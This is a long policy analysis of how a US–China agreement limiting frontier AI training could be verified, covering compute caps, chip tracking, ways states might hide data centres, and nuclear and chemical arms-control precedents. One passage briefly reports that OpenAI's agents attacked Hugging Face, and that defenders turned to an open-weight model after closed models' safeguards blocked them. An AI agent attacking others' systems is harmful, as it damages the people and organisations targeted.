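Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to the Russian news report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (АиФ, 2026). *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the Americans had cut back the G20's own agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet. The known topics for their meeting are tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the tariff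 truce. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami.

Han Lin of the Asia Group, a consultancy, calls the summit the "last chance" for companies that want something from Beijing, because Democrats take control of Congress in January. Democrats may restrain Trump's tariffs, which would help China. But they too want tighter technology export controls, so Beijing has little reason to expect looser chip controls if it waits.

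## What a binding agreement could contain and how it could be checked

Researchers and AI executives have drafted several limits on frontier AI that the United States and China could agree to. A binding agreement also needs a way for each country to check the other's compliance, and a response to violations. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines this checking, called verification, as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) points out that governments may refuse even an attractive limit if they cannot verify it.

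### Proposals from narrow to broad

The narrowest proposal, which Amodei made to the UN Security Council, is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He wanted mutual checks to follow and then, as Roytburg reports, a global alert system. The ban would apply to every country. It would not slow frontier development, because it restricts one use of AI and not the models themselves. Compliance would be hard to check, since a single laboratory running one copy of a model could break the ban.

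Governments could more easily check whether a model refuses to help with such weapons, but they would need to agree on a test. Amodei asked for "common global standards for testing AI models", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible rule that would require developers to test how much a frontier model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Developers could not widely deploy a model that failed until they had fixed the problem.

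A ban on certain capabilities would go further and stop the developer from continuing to train the model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, see a problem with waiting for a dangerous capability to appear, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire one. A developer may find out only after training the model, and governments would then have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones.

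A cap on training compute avoids this problem by setting a limit on operations before a training run begins. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, four of which set a specific limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, adds a timetable. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 once AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040.

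Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have exceeded the limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

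| Proposal | What it limits | Who must comply | What triggers a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons ban | One use of AI | Every country | Evidence of that use; Amodei set no standard |
| Testing standards | Wide release of untested models | Frontier developers | A missing or failed test |
| Prohibited capabilities | Further training or wide use of a dangerous model | Frontier developers | A model that shows the capability |
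| Training cap | Operations in one training run | Owners and users of large clusters | A run above the cap, or an undeclared cluster |
| MIRI's halt | Training, research and unmonitored chips | The US and China first, then nearly all countries | Any of these violations |

The first two proposals would barely slow frontier development, if at all, so they could make AI safer without answering the China objection. The other three would restrain both countries. The training cap has the most detailed verification plans of those three.

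### Declaring and counting chips

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory onward and rerunning parts of a developer's training to check its claims. Later schemes build on both ideas.

Suppose the United States and China agree on a cap of 10²⁷ operations. Under Baker and colleagues' framework, companies first declare every cluster as powerful as thousands of advanced chips, and what they use it for. Inspectors then have to verify that these declarations are accurate and complete.

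New chips are fairly easy to count because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the world's most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and follow it to a declared data centre. They would also need access to the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips.

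Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest but leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch has found the buildings that hold 15% of the chips, though it searched only for large sites.

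Plan A would track 98.5% of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Even that would leave 300,000 of today's chips untracked, enough for several large clusters.

### Finding hidden sites

Since some chips will escape the count, inspectors also have to look for buildings that could house them. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below.

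Electricity records also help identify data centres, which draw almost the same power day and night, but smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern. A site with 100 H100 chips is hard to spot because it fits in a 12-metre shipping container and its cooling units look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

These sizes determine how long a cheater would need to reach the cap. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second when training at low precision, so *n* hidden chips reach a cap of *C* operations after *C*/(*n* × 10¹⁵) seconds.

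| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Visible to satellites if nobody hides it? | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 4 months | 3 years | 300 years |
| 1,000 | Unlikely | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Under a cap of 10²⁷ operations, a site too small for satellites to notice would need more than three years to exceed the limit. Under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴, a container full of chips could exceed it in four months. That violation would not by itself give the cheater a lead, because existing models already exceed 10²⁴ operations. Breakout, an advantage gained by leaving or secretly breaking the agreement, would require a much larger run or a much better method.

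Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. According to Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply. A state could therefore power such a site without using the public grid.

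A government could even hide a data center under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that 100,000 chips could train a model there, but only under demanding conditions. Inspectors would be most likely to detect the site during construction or repairs, and underwater microphones could help. A data center in a disused mine would be easier to maintain, and the government could pass off its construction as ordinary mining.

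The comparison of racing and restraint found that each side must catch cheating before the cheater gains a permanent lead. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a site must be for inspectors to find it, but not how long the search would take, and there seems to be no published estimate of that. For a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips and a cap of 10²⁷, inspectors would have about four months, plus whatever time the cheater spent on construction and preparation.

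### Checking what declared chips do

After locating a data centre, inspectors would still need to check whether its owner is keeping to the cap. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model. Inspectors could pick some of the intervals between copies at random, repeat that part of the training on computers they trust, and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 60 random intervals would catch at least one falsified interval about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A clever developer might forge intervals that pass, so Baker and colleagues want further tests for forgeries.

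Repeating the declared work cannot reveal an undeclared run on the same chips. To find one, inspectors could install power meters and check whether the chips used more electricity than the declared work required. They could also sample the data passing between chips. But small violations may fall within the margin of error. If the meters could not detect 2% of the activity in a cluster of 100,000 chips, the owner could divert the equivalent of 2,000 chips. An undeclared run on that many chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about six days but would need 16 years to reach 10²⁷.

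Chips could also keep their own records. In one design, a chip signs a certificate stating which code and data it used to produce a model, and inspectors compare the certificates with the declaration. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers these counters a weak defence against cheating because engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari also cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cloud data centres whose operators cooperated, but nobody has tested it systematically against operators who disguise their work.

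Baker and colleagues sort verification methods into six layers: security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic, power meters and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. In principle, each layer could verify compliance on its own. If each independently caught half of all violations, the six together would miss about 1.6%, while the last three, which rely on people, would together miss 12.5%.

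Those three are the closest to ready, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project would take an enormous risk, and so would an American who revealed a classified one to Chinese inspectors.

### Keeping secrets from inspectors

Training records contain almost everything a competitor needs to copy a model, so inspecting them could leak trade secrets. Sceptics say that countries would refuse such inspections and that the United States, unable to be sure that China was slowing down, would have to race. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* sets out this argument, though its title suggests that the article disagrees.

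Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records in a secure computer room, so that in principle each side can trust the result without trusting the other. The inspecting country supplies and guards the computers to prevent anyone from rigging the test. The other country controls everything that leaves the room, so inspectors take away little more than a "pass" or "fail".

A technology called Confidential Computing could do something similar within the chip by keeping data encrypted from everyone except an approved program. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot safety evaluation with Anthropic. But current versions probably wouldn't stop a determined government. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such security features made by Intel and its competitor AMD.

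### Responding to a violation

Inspectors will sometimes find something suspicious but inconclusive, such as a power reading that doesn't match the declared work. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors ask for an explanation, then investigate, and then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. They also suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory. Whether a government promptly reported a company's violation would help show whether the government was complicit.

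If one country seriously violated the agreement, the other could resume its own training, impose sanctions or cut off chips. MIRI's draft also allows countries to disrupt a superintelligence project if pressure fails. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Since neither is likely to vote to punish itself, each would ultimately have to rely on its own ability to retaliate.

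A country could also break out openly. With a million chips in declared data centres, it could expel the inspectors and reach 10²⁷ operations in 12 days. The other side would know immediately but would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting countries keep their chips makes breakout faster. If countries instead dismantled their chips and factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but they would lose the use of today's AI. Open breakout favours the country with more chips, currently the United States, so Beijing might ask for a limit on total compute as well as on each training run.

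### Readiness and cost

Governments could begin some checks soon. Scher and Thiergart estimate that spying, interviews and whistleblower programmes would take less than a year to prepare. Satellite searches for large sites already work, and cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses.

The hardware would take longer. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. He cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip companies started at the beginning of 2027, the meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and 2035. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* estimates one to two years, but only for development. Under that plan's timetable, the pause would begin in 2035, so even the slower estimate might be just fast enough.

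Delay could also make an agreement harder to check. Plan A assumes that the two countries have about ten years before someone could build up computing power that nobody can track. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated in a few companies for much longer than it takes to develop the hardware.

The main published cost estimate, by Baker and colleagues, is $120 billion to replace four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each. Replacing all 20.2 million of today's chips at the same price would cost about $600 billion. Attaching separate meters and network devices to existing chips should be much cheaper, which is one reason to prefer that approach at first.

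A high cap seems checkable within a few years, because violating it would require a large site for a long time. A low cap such as MIRI's would be much harder to check, because inspectors would have to find a few hundred chips that could be in any of millions of ordinary buildings.

### Better algorithms and scattered chips

A fixed cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a cap of 10²⁷ operations would permit a model that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁹ operations today, or 243 times the cap.

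Governments could lower the cap every year to compensate, but inspectors would then have to find smaller sites. In five years, on this trend, a hidden cluster of about 40 chips could do what takes 10,000 today. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as the cap falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared sites would remain feasible for longer.

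MIRI proposes restricting research as well. Scher and his colleagues argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. A ban would also be much harder to verify than a cap on training, because a researcher can have a useful idea without a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that governments could misuse the methods for checking researchers, and that publishing the methods could help people evade them.

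A less ambitious answer accepts that the cap will eventually fail. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification could instead give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before everyone can build such models. *Agreements Have a Clock* likewise argues that growth in compute limits how long any such agreement can last, a particular problem for a five-year pause.

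Developers might also spread training over many small sites. A thousand containers with 100 chips each would have the computing power of a 100,000-chip data centre without its cooling towers. Slow connections between sites currently make such training less efficient, but methods that need less communication are improving. Baker and colleagues would therefore count chips under one owner's control as one cluster, wherever they are. This makes sense as a legal rule, but inspectors could apply it only if they had tracked the chips from the factory.

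### What a training cap leaves out

A cap on training does not limit how much a company uses the models it already has. The company could use thousands of copies of a model for its own research, and if they were good enough, they might find better algorithms that make the cap obsolete. Scher and colleagues therefore propose stopping training before AI can automate its own development. If a model that can do this already exists, governments would also have to control its use, which requires more intrusive inspections.

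Inspectors who monitor a declared data centre can check large-scale internal use of AI as well as training, and could use some of the same equipment for both. Tests of a company's public products alone would miss internal use. Even with inspectors in the data centre, a small amount of dangerous use could go unnoticed.

Published open-weight models are a harder case, because an agreement can limit only how much people improve them. MIRI's draft prohibits using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model. But anyone could keep 16 H100s without monitoring, and those chips could perform that many operations in about ten weeks, so the rule would depend partly on people obeying it without inspection.

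Removing these models from circulation would also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. According to Roytburg, the staff used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

### Third countries

A deal between the US and China would not bind other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years.

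The two governments would have considerable influence over other countries in that time, because together they could deny chips to those that refused to join and offer those that joined access to monitored data centres. China's World AI Cooperation Organization started in July 2026 with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy, so Beijing could help bring in governments that would distrust an American invitation. But both governments would have to enforce the rules against their own partners, including companies that rent out chips in Southeast Asia or the Gulf.

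### Approval in Washington and China's price

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so even the incoming Democratic majority would need many Republican votes. A president could instead sign an executive agreement without the Senate's approval, but the next president could abandon it more easily than a treaty. Congress could also approve an agreement by ordinary law, with majorities in both houses.

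Whichever route the president chose, Congress would probably have to pass a law requiring companies to declare their chips, admit inspectors and stop at the cap. A binding agreement with China would therefore require the kind of domestic regulation against which opponents raise the China objection. Congress could meet that objection by making the law take effect only once China had accepted the same limits and inspections. Under this conditional restraint, opponents could no longer say that the law binds only Americans.

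Verification could make it easier for Washington to offer Beijing the relief from export controls it wants. If inspectors could see how Chinese companies used American chips, the United States could sell those companies more chips without giving up control over what they trained. Baker and colleagues suggest that such checks could replace some of today's blanket bans. But China might not trust monitoring devices built into American chips, so the two countries would probably have to design the devices together and take random samples apart.

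Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that their proposed halt would give up the American technological lead, risk leaking sensitive information and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A cap somewhat above today's largest training runs would do less harm and preserve more of the lead, but it would also leave China behind, so Beijing would have less reason to sign. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds that even a slowdown that preserves the leader's advantage shortens the time its rival later needs to catch up. An American who cares mainly about staying ahead could therefore oppose a slowdown even if both sides complied fully.

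### Who would accept a verified slowdown

Executives of the leading American companies sound more willing than their government. At the Security Council, Amodei promised Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe. Sam Altman said OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. Neither promise depends on China or commits either company to a particular cap. Amodei also wants to keep the American lead, so he might reject an agreement that gave it up.

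The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, which he called "the product of choices". A verified limit would test that claim, because the companies could no longer point to a rival that was free to continue.

The Trump administration has shown no interest in such a limit. The day before, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to limit cooperation to sharing best practices. It also reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation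 and emergency response mechanisms. Fu's position is friendlier to an agreement, but it does not include a limit on training or an offer to admit inspectors.

Even MIRI's researchers write that neither government is worried enough to accept the halt they propose, and they suggest building up to it in stages. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes in the meantime. For example, each country could let the other install meters in one of its commercial data centres, and the host would then try to fool them. This would require no cap and probably no treaty, and it would provide the first measurements of how long it takes to detect cheating.

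## What arms control shows

Governments that distrust each other usually arm without any agreed limit. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why, since two rivals could keep the same balance of power more cheaply if both armed less. Their answer is that inspections thorough enough to expose cheating can also show an enemy where to attack, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off. Without that risk, a country could prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect whatever it liked, so fear of cheating alone doesn't fully explain why agreements are rare. They found the trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

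### When rivals can agree

A deal needs no inspectors if each side can watch the other well enough with its own spies and satellites. Otherwise, at least one side has to open itself to the other. In a slightly simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, a country keeps its promise not to arm when

[*w* + *m*(1 − *w*)] × *S* ≥ *w* × *G* − *k*

Here *w* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *m* is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two countries save by having a deal, *G* is what a successful cheater gains, and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose *w* is 10%, *S* is 2 and *k* is 0.1. If a successful cheater gains 5, the other side must have at least an 11% chance of noticing an attempt in each period. If the gain is 20, it must have at least a 94% chance.

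Now suppose that any inspection with more than a 60% chance of catching an attempt would reveal enough military secrets to tempt the inspecting country to exploit them. The two countries can then agree in the first case but not in the second.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships at Washington in 1922 and at London in 1930. The treaties had no inspectors and did not need them, because battleships took years to build and shipyards built them where spies and reporters could see them. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so any limit required intrusive inspections. Britain opposed these partly because they could show France that British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

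Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction left by the time the United States invaded in 2003, yet it had obstructed inspectors for years. According to Coe and Vaynman, the office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. Most American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. If Beijing or Washington refused to let inspectors into its data centres, that would likewise be weak evidence of cheating.

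### Counting missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in May 1972. SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against such missiles. A similar freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 1972 freeze succeeded because satellites had by then improved enough to count missile silos.

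*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Soviet leaders refused inspections for fear of espionage, so the only authorised checks were satellites and other national intelligence. Each side later accused the other of violations, but not of massive ones, and the ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries kept competing by putting more warheads on each missile. A cap on training compute could similarly shift competition from larger training runs to better algorithms.

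The United States and the Soviet Union did not need identical motives to agree on arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) sorts agreements by whether they seek disarmament, stability or an advantage over the rival, and describes how the Nixon administration combined these aims in the ABM Treaty.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could easily lose track of these missiles because they travelled on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, but then realised it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors would learn about its stealth technology and radar.

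The negotiators settled on inspections of declared sites and continuous monitoring at a few factory gates. One problem, described in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), was that the banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation, without learning much else about the permitted missile.

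The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In 2014, 26 years after the treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile, and it withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. If so, the treaty collapsed because the United States could not make Russia comply after detecting the violation.

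### Germs, chemicals and uranium

Like AI, biology, chemistry and nuclear power have civilian uses, which makes them closer comparisons than missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no formal verification, as Baker and colleagues note. After signing it, the Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that posed as civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The Soviet Union was therefore able to violate an unverified ban for well over a decade, even though the accident had given outsiders a strong clue.

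The inspection system under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has worked well for declared weapons but much less well for hidden ones. Inspectors watched members destroy their declared stockpiles, a task that ended in 2023, and they also visit commercial chemical plants. During the negotiations, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but Baker and colleagues report that none has ever taken place. Syria joined in 2013, declared its stocks and let inspectors remove them, yet its forces used chemical weapons again.

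The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has the same weakness, and its obligations are unequal. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France may keep nuclear weapons. All other members renounce them and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, these five countries promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

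Members declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check it every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn it into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion. Baker found no case in which a government tried to take a bomb's worth of material from a declared facility under these inspections. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the agency did not notice.

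Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb around 1990. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, which they usually learn about from national intelligence agencies. Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have since adopted the protocol. Seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while bound by the treaty, but none acquired them while still a member. North Korea withdrew before acquiring them.

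The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal terms made it harder to accept, partly because countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their civilian industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. China joined in 1992 as one of the five countries the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that froze the American lead would put China on the disadvantaged side, and Beijing would probably want a similar gesture, such as letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

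Negotiators have usually failed to limit technologies that are useful everywhere and whose military uses look like their civilian ones. In the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Almost any spacecraft that can approach a satellite can also damage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but they could not find an acceptable way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. The talks produced no ban.

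Some American analysts think the whole record of arms control is bad. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is so eager to protect agreements that it is "loath to call out" violations and keeps honouring a deal long after its opponents have stopped (NIPP, 2026). Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, adds that the United States wants to preserve the international order while its rivals want to overturn it, so their aims in any negotiation are incompatible.

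The first complaint has some support, since the United States stayed in the INF Treaty for five years after accusing Russia of violating it. The second would also have ruled out Soviet cooperation, yet the Soviet Union wanted to overturn the international order and still destroyed its intermediate-range missiles. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers cooperated on arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The United States and China lead in AI as clearly as those two led in nuclear weapons, so they might also share an interest in slowing everyone behind them.

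### Why China stays out of nuclear limits

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. The pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020 and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming, so both governments relied on their own intelligence. The treaty expired in February 2026. According to *Vì sao Trung Quốc từ chối hiệp ước hạt nhân*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, Trump had rejected a Russian offer to extend it because he wanted a new agreement that included China.

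China's Foreign Ministry refused that month, saying its arsenal was not on the same level. China has about 620 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, though it has added about 100 a year since 2023. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Tiền Phong that Beijing already limits itself to the minimum it needs to retaliate. Joining would mean strict inspections of a much smaller force. He also said the United States had left the ABM and INF treaties and that Beijing sees American arms control as a geopolitical tool. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said American missile defences, precision weapons and emerging technologies could weaken China's ability to strike back.

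Most of these reasons would also apply to AI. The United States has roughly eight times as many warheads as China and, by Alexander's estimate, ten times as much computing power. A country that far behind gains little from a freeze and has more to fear from inspectors. Trump told Fox News in November that the Chinese had offered to stop building if he would "reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The equivalent in AI would be a demand that American companies shut down some of their chips before China accepted a cap.

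The position may be softening. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026) reports that Trump called for three-way arms talks on 25 September. On 19 November he, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for the three countries' first summit. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They did not agree on any limits.

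Reports differ on what Xi conceded. Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China still insists on deep American and Russian cuts before it accepts limits. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi's statement at the summit omitted that condition. The omission doesn't mean Xi offered to drop it, so the coming dialogue will be better evidence of China's position than either report.

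The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with small steps, such as advance warning of missile launches. Beijing voluntarily warned Washington before missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, although it rejects calls to commit to new agreements of this kind. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, has a more ambitious idea. He thinks China would stay below New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has, so it could promise to observe the limit without giving up much. A high cap on AI training runs might appeal to Beijing for the same reason, since American companies would reach it first.

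### Unanswered calls

China and the United States have found it easier to set up communication channels than to use them. In January 1998, they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which naval and air officers meet to discuss how to avoid accidents. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The American crew landed on the island, where China held them for 11 days. For hours, Chinese officials did not answer the American ambassador's calls. The maritime agreement had set up regular meetings, but no one in Beijing had both the duty to answer calls and the authority to respond.

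A defence hotline followed in 2008, but it did not solve the problem. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Officials also held nuclear talks in November 2023, but China then declined to continue them because the United States was supplying arms to Taiwan.

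Beijing has tended to treat communication as a favour it can withdraw, while Washington wants it most when relations are worst. Beijing could therefore stop answering the new AI incident channel during a dispute over Taiwan or chips. Chinese officials have also suspected that reliable crisis lines would make American patrols near their coast safer and so more frequent, but this concern hardly applies to an accident with AI agents, which neither government wants.

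A channel with a permanent staff might hold up better. The United States and Russia have nuclear risk reduction centres that operate around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the American centre reassured Moscow that the United States was not preparing to attack. The European Council on Foreign Relations proposes that China set up its own centre. At Shenzhen, according to Kang, Xi suggested a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers.

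### The 2015 promise on hacking

In September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. The deal did not cover spying on each other's governments. It is the closest precedent for an AI agreement between the two countries because it restricted what each did with software. It had no inspectors, but companies and the security firms they hired could look for intruders in the companies' networks.

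At first the promise seemed to work. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that the intrusions it detected by China-based groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement and soon after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces, and the US government was preparing sanctions just before he made the promise.

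Relations worsened after 2017, and by late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the agreement. That December, prosecutors charged two men they linked to the Ministry of State Security with hacking technology companies and their suppliers. The alleged hacking ran from 2006 into 2018, so some of the theft may never have stopped. China denied the charges.

One explanation is that Beijing complied while it feared sanctions and stopped once a trade war had begun anyway. Another is that the work passed from easily detected military units to more careful hackers in the Ministry of State Security. Both fit the evidence, since outsiders would have seen fewer intrusions either way. A better test would have required evidence of what the hackers were doing, as well as what their victims noticed. Testing only a company's public AI models has the same limitation.

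### AI and nuclear weapons compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Missiles, bombers, enriched uranium | Chips and data centres, but not copies of a model |
| Civilian value | Mostly electricity | Most industries |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Speed of change | Years or decades | Months |
| Visibility of tests | Sensors detect explosions far away | Developers can test in private |
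| Danger of accidents | Leaders broadly agree on it | Leaders dispute it |

AI looks worse in most rows. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and rates AI the hardest to control on every one. It argues that inspectors can tell nuclear power plants from bomb programs because plants use low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium, whereas civilian and military AI are the same technology.

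This is a strong objection to a ban on military AI, and to the Shenzhen understanding that Bessent described. It matters less for a cap on training, which treats a hospital's model and an army's model alike. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to tell military ones from civilian ones. That ban would have been easier to check but far too costly for the economy. A training cap would also be easier to check, but it would give up whatever civilian benefits models above the cap would have brought.

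Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspection than it seems. Inspectors already visit private chemical plants and nuclear power stations. Companies in both industries have feared industrial espionage, and governments responded by limiting what inspectors may see.

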